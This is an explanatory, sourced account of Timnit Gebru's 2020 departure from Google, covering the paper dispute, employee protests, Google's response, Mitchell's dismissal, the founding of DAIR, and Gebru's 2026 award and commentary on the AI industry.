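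In *Kelley v. California Unemployment Insurance Appeals Board*, the court held that the company had fired Kelley. Rubin (2014) wrote that her lawyer had made requests, not ultimatums, and that the company could have waited to see whether she turned up for work. He added that an employee might count as quitting if she made an unequivocal demand as a condition of staying, the employer had no duty to meet it, and she reasonably knew that the demand would end her job.

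Gebru's email was closer to an ultimatum than Kelley's requests were, which supports Google's position. But Google could have refused her conditions and agreed on a leaving date, as she had proposed, instead of ending her employment that night.

These rules decide only who gets unemployment benefits, not whether a dismissal was lawful. An employer in California often needs no particular reason to dismiss someone. CalChamber's *Terminating Employee Who Has Given Two Weeks’ Notice* (2015), advice for employers from the state's chamber of commerce, says that an at-will employer that does not require notice need not pay for the rest of a notice period. Google may therefore have fired Gebru without breaking any rule about notice.

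It is more accurate to say that Google fired Gebru on 2 December than that she resigned, although she had given the company an opportunity by saying that she might leave.

### Explanations of Google's motive

Any explanation has to cover both the order to retract the paper and Gebru's abrupt exit two weeks later. These were separate decisions, and evidence that explains one often does not explain the other.

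Commercial interest is the most common explanation of the order. Google's search business, which already relied on BERT, took in $26.3 billion in one quarter of 2020. Fortune (2020) cited a 2017 forecast, made before BERT existed, that language software would be a $22.3 billion annual market by 2025. A Google employee who knew the review process told Simonite that resistance grew "the closer the research started getting to search and ads". If Gebru remembers the meeting of 19 November correctly, product leaders were among those who objected.

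Another Google researcher, Nicholas Carlini, complained in an internal email that company lawyers had changed a different paper on language models, which was published after Gebru's exit. He said the changes played down the problems the paper reported and removed references to Google's technology.

Commercial worries would explain a demand for edits more easily than a retraction order with a one-week deadline. Dean had encouraged Gebru to work on the ethics of language software, and the paper discussed OpenAI's GPT-3 as well as Google's BERT. Other Google researchers told Simonite that managers often worried about AI papers, but that authors could usually work through the objections.

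Some people suspected a turf battle, in which other responsible AI teams with closer ties to Google's products felt that Gebru's group was intruding on their work. Two such teams had attended the September meeting on language models, to which Gebru's team had not been invited. Gebru has said she suspects certain vice presidents who did not respect her team's expertise, but she did not name them. The turf-battle explanation has the least evidence, as Simonite reports it only as something people surmised.

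Google told Simonite that managers were not more open about their feedback partly because they feared Gebru would spread it around the company. That fear would explain why Bengio read a document aloud, but not the order to retract. The secrecy also made matters worse, since it was one of her main complaints to the mailing list.

Kacholia's reply is the best evidence about the exit itself, and people read it in opposite ways. Google's supporters can say that the company ended Gebru's employment early because of her conduct as a manager. The staff petition called the mailing-list email a "pretext", according to ITPro's *Fired female Google AI scientist claims she was 'constantly dehumanized'*. Gebru believed Google wanted to warn other employees not to speak up, and she blamed racism and sexism as well as censorship.

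Her earlier complaints about the treatment of women give the charge of retaliation some support, as does the timing of her exit. Kahn (2020) reported in *Google ethics researcher’s departure renews worries the company is silencing whistleblowers* that on 2 December the National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency, accused Google of illegally dismissing workers who had helped organise protests. However, that case concerned other people and was then only an accusation.

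It is hard to separate a response to misconduct from retaliation, because Google objected to an email that criticised Google. Some of the email was criticism that an employer ought to tolerate, but other parts, such as telling colleagues to give up on their diversity documents, were awkward from a manager. Even researchers who thought Gebru had behaved badly told Simonite that the company's response was ham-handed. Gebru compared her treatment with that of people who had committed gross misconduct and left with $80 million and "a nice little exit". The comparison shows that Google knew how to let someone go quietly, but not how Google would have treated another manager who had sent the same two emails.

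## The staff petition, Google's changes and the founding of DAIR

Gebru's supporters published an open letter, "Standing with Dr. Timnit Gebru", on the blogging site Medium late on 3 December 2020, the day after she lost her job. According to *Google's targeted firing of Timnit Gebru*, in the newsletter alphabetworkers, the letter came from the people who ran the Google Walkout for Real Change account, which dated from the 2018 walkout. Google employees signed on an internal page and outsiders signed by email.

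### The petition and the team's own demands

The signatories wanted Dean and the others who had rejected the paper to explain the process to the Ethical AI team, and Google to tell the public what had happened. In *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher*, Kahn (2020) reported that they also called on Google Research to commit to research integrity and academic freedom. They did not ask Google to rehire Gebru. Google declined to comment on the letter.

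The letter, at least as TechTarget quotes it, wrongly gave the share of Black employees at Google as 1.6 per cent, which was the share of Black women in Google's American workforce. Google's 2020 diversity report put the share of all Black employees at 3.4 per cent, which Kahn noted was up from 2.4 per cent in 2014.

Early counts of the petition's signatories differ, partly because the number was rising quickly. Kahn's count is from the morning of Friday 4 December, and SBS's *Google researcher Timnit Gebru wrote a staff email about ‘marginalised voices’* gives much higher figures for the same day. People of Color in Tech (2020) and MIT Technology Review (2020) published later counts.

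| Date in December 2020 | Count from | Google employees | All signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4th, mid-morning in California | Kahn | nearly 600 | over 1,400 |
| 4th | SBS | over 1,400 | over 3,300 |
| 10th | People of Color in Tech | 2,278 | 5,392 |
| 15th | MIT Technology Review | over 2,600 | about 6,900 |

The number 1,400 appears in both of the first two rows with different meanings. Someone may have mixed up the totals, or the count may have more than doubled during the day. The 2,600 employees were only about 2 per cent of the workforce of Alphabet, Google's parent company, but that was a large protest over one researcher's job.

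On 16 December Alex Hanna, a sociologist on the Ethical AI team, sent a letter with the team's further demands to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and other officials. Eidelson and Bergen (2020), in *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher*, report that the team wanted Google to offer Gebru a more senior job than the one she had lost, and wanted Dean and Kacholia to apologise to her. The team no longer trusted Kacholia and did not want to report to her. The researchers also insisted on being free to do work that went against Google's short-term commercial interests and to examine competitors' AI.

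The next day nine Democratic members of Congress, led by Representative Yvette Clarke and Senator Ron Wyden, wrote to Pichai. They asked how Google dealt with bias in large language models and how it had handled the paper. The letter did not oblige Google to change anything.

Some employees had been planning the Alphabet Workers Union for about a year and meant to launch it later in 2021. They moved the launch up to early January because of Gebru's exit, according to Michigan Public (2021).

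### Google's response

Pichai wrote to employees on 9 December. He apologised that Gebru's departure had led some of them to doubt their place at Google, and he promised to look into what had happened. He did not say the company had been wrong to end her employment. He suggested that Google might have used "de-escalation strategies", and Gebru objected on Twitter that this portrayed her as an angry Black woman.

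During the inquiry, Google suspended Gebru's co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, who had said publicly that racism and sexism played a part in Gebru's exit. According to Simonite's sources inside Google, Mitchell wrote a script to retrieve notes she had kept in her corporate Gmail account about incidents she considered discriminatory. Google said on 20 January 2021 that she had set off an internal security system. The new union, to which she belonged, said it was concerned that the suspension was retaliation.

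Google dismissed Mitchell on 19 February. *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (Kahn, 2021) quotes the company's statement that she had removed "confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees". Her purpose and Google's complaint are compatible, since an automated search for evidence of discrimination could easily pick up other people's data. Both sides agree that she used a script, but Google did not publish the documents or its findings, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the breach was. Google had a stronger case against Mitchell than against Gebru, because it named a security violation and investigated for a month before dismissing her.

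In the same week, Google put Marian Croak in charge of several responsible AI teams, including the Ethical AI team. Croak was one of the company's most senior Black executives, and she had asked Gebru for a copy of the draft but never received it. Members of the Ethical AI team complained that they had learned of the reorganisation from the press.

Google also finished its inquiry that week but did not release the findings. In an email to staff on the day of Mitchell's dismissal, Dean acknowledged that the company should have handled the situation more sensitively. He said he regretted that it had led some people to question their place at Google. The company promised to consider progress on diversity when assessing senior executives, assign more staff to retaining employees, and adopt new procedures for sensitive departures.

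These measures met few of the protesters' demands:

| Demand | Made by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the decision publicly | Open letter | Dean's original explanation only; inquiry findings not released |
| Commit to research integrity and academic freedom | Both letters | A promise of clearer review rules |
| Offer Gebru a more senior job | Team | No |
| Dean and Kacholia to apologise to Gebru | Team | Dean expressed regret to staff about the effect on them |
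| Take Kacholia out of the reporting line | Team | Yes, in effect, when Croak took over |
| Racial literacy training for managers | Team | Not among the measures announced in February |

Executives made the promise about review rules at a staff meeting that February, according to a recording heard by Reuters. Dean called the review of sensitive topics confusing and said he had asked a senior research director, Zoubin Ghahramani, to clarify it. Another executive said that teams were trying out a questionnaire to assess a project's risk early, and that most papers would need no extra vetting. Assessing risk early would have helped with Gebru's complaint that objections arrived after approval, but it would not have given researchers a right to publish work that executives disliked.

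Google's later restrictions on publishing had a different purpose. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, which had absorbed Google Brain two years before, was delaying some papers on generative AI by six months if it considered them strategically important. Researchers told the newspaper that vetting had become stricter and that the company wanted to keep ideas from competitors. Google still decides what its scientists may publish, but the newspaper did not link the delays to Gebru's case.

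### Departures, sponsorship and grants

Several people left Google because of Gebru's exit or soon after it. David Baker, an engineering director who worked on user safety, resigned in January 2021 after 16 years and said her exit had ended his desire to stay. Vinesh Kannan, a software engineer, also left because of how Google had treated her.

Samy Bengio's reasons for leaving are less clear. He had written in December that he was stunned by what had happened to Gebru, and he lost some of his teams in the February reorganisation. But his farewell message in April did not mention her, and he soon took a job at Apple. Losing those teams could by itself explain his departure.

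Nicholas Carlini had complained that company lawyers softened one of his papers. Because he had no part in the quarrel over Gebru's conduct, his complaint supports the view that Google's review interfered with other people's work on language models too.

FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship in March 2021, the same month it published "Stochastic Parrots". Luke Stark, who studied the social effects of AI at Western University in Canada, turned down a $60,000 Google research award. Two roboticists, Hadas Kress-Gazit and Scott Niekum, withdrew from a workshop Google was hosting. Others pledged not to work for Google until it met the walkout organisers' demands.

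None of this threatened Google financially, and $60,000 probably mattered more to Stark than to the company. But Google's standing with researchers suffered, as Dean later admitted. Joy Buolamwini, Gebru's co-author on "Gender Shades", had said within two days of the exit that it severely undermined Google's credibility on AI ethics. Google kept investing in the field, and in May 2021 Croak said the company planned to double its responsible AI staff to 200.

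### An institute outside the companies

Two weeks after leaving Google, Gebru told MIT Technology Review that researchers needed options besides working for corporations or for DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. She did not think companies should stop employing ethics researchers, but she thought those researchers needed legal protection, and that without it they risked doing what Mitchell called "fig leaf" work. She did not see universities as a simple alternative, because in her view they shared the companies' racism and sexism and took too much of their money.

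Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) on 2 December 2021, exactly a year after her exit. It began with $3.7 million from foundations, including Ford, Open Society, the Kapor Center and the MacArthur Foundation, which described the institute as a counter to the influence of large technology companies on AI. "Distributed" means people work from wherever they live, so a researcher in Africa does not have to move to California and lose touch with the community she studies.

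DAIR also hires people for what they know from experience. Its staff page in late 2025 listed about two dozen staff, fellows, students and advisers, although some of the student biographies looked several years old. One of the fellows, Adrienne Williams, had been an Amazon delivery driver. Another, Krystal Kauffman, led an organisation of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Meron Estefanos, a radio journalist, had spent 17 years negotiating the release of kidnapped refugees. At least four of the staff, including Gebru and Hanna, had worked at Google. The page also listed Emily Bender.

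The institute's first research fellow, Raesetje Sefala, studied how apartheid still shapes South African towns. Official statistics there put townships, the areas to which the apartheid state confined Black people, in the same category as wealthy suburbs. Sefala, Gebru and three colleagues combined land-use maps and building coordinates with 6,768 satellite images taken between 2006 and 2017, then labelled the land in each image as wealthy residential, non-wealthy residential, non-residential or vacant. Their main product was the resulting dataset, which researchers could use to train software and follow how a neighbourhood changed. It also showed that a small team could do such work cheaply. Sefala's team pointed out that others had spent over $1 million labelling much smaller collections.

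The Data Workers' Inquiry, which began publishing in 2024, dealt with the people who label training data and moderate content. Milagros Miceli, a sociologist at DAIR and the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, led the project. She and her colleagues paid 15 of these workers, in countries including Kenya, Venezuela and Germany, to investigate their own workplaces. The workers chose the questions and published essays, films and comics. Several described low pay, lasting psychological harm from violent material, and confidentiality agreements that made them afraid to talk. Fifteen accounts cannot show how common these conditions are, as a survey could, but workers may tell a colleague things they would not tell a visiting academic, particularly if they fear losing their jobs.

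DAIR also works on languages that large companies serve badly. Asmelash Teka Hadgu, a part-time fellow, co-founded Lesan, a company that built machine translation for Amharic and Tigrinya, two languages of Ethiopia and Eritrea. At DAIR he works on open tools for analysing social media posts in these and related languages. This work addresses the neglect of some languages, which "Stochastic Parrots" had criticised.

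In June 2026 Gebru told *Scientific American* that science funding should no longer come from corporations or the military. She named Te Hiku Media, a small organisation in New Zealand that makes tools for reviving a language, as an example for DAIR. It had built its own computing cluster instead of renting computers from Google or Amazon. Gebru thought small budgets encouraged invention, and said the industry's habit of assuming unlimited data and chips made computer science less interesting.

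Foundation money makes DAIR independent of Google but not of its funders, who can lose interest or steer research towards their own priorities. DAIR also has less access to the systems it criticises. Gebru's team at Google could sometimes get a product changed from within, but an outside institute has to work with what companies release, and one with a small budget cannot afford to train a model of comparable size to study. However, Google cannot order DAIR to withdraw a paper.

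Some critics also find DAIR's work too polemical. Hanna and Bender's podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 (2026), ridicules claims about AI and had reached its 84th episode by August 2026. In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that the pursuit of human-level AI grew out of a group of ideologies with roots in eugenics. Critics replied that the two had lumped together people who disagree with one another and judged ideas by their origins. Such arguments make it easier for companies to dismiss the institute as hostile, though they don't affect whether Sefala's maps or the workers' accounts are accurate.

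### Gebru's account and recognition in 2026

Google still maintained in June 2021 that Gebru had resigned, Simonite reported. Gebru has continued to say that the company fired her, but descriptions of the reason vary. Her biography on DAIR's site says she was fired for raising issues of discrimination at work. In August 2026, her social media profile cited both her writing about the dangers of large language models and her efforts to draw attention to discrimination. The summary of an interview that month, Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), mentions only the paper.

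The account that gives two reasons for Gebru's exit fits the evidence best, since the dispute began with the paper but Kacholia's reply cited the mailing-list email, which was largely about discrimination. Gebru said in December 2020 that she did not think the outcome was just about the paper. In an interview published by Fortune (2022), she said, "I don't think the paper would have made waves if they didn't fire me," and added that she was glad of the attention but wished she had kept her job.

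On 30 September 2026 Gebru won a Right Livelihood Award, a Swedish prize often called the "alternative Nobel". She was one of four recipients chosen from 200 nominations from 72 countries, according to ABC News' *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* (2026). Her citation in Right Livelihood's *2026 Announcement* (2026) is for "challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence" and does not mention Google. The foundation scheduled the presentation for 1 December in Stockholm.

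She used the publicity to criticise the whole industry. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accused the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI of marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves. She called warnings that AI could threaten human existence overblown and said the companies were really engaged in regulatory capture, gaining control of the rules meant for them. The charge about lobbying could be true even if the warnings are sound, since a company can exploit a real danger. "Faulty" is also an incomplete description, because AI systems have now solved long-open problems in mathematics.

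Gebru's memoir, *Deep Unlearning*, is due in early 2027. Scientific American's *Stories by Timnit Gebru* lists her forthcoming "memoir and manifesto" as *The View from Somewhere*, apparently an earlier title for the same book. In 2020 she had criticised scientists for teaching students to aim for a "view from nowhere" that leaves their own point of view out of their work.
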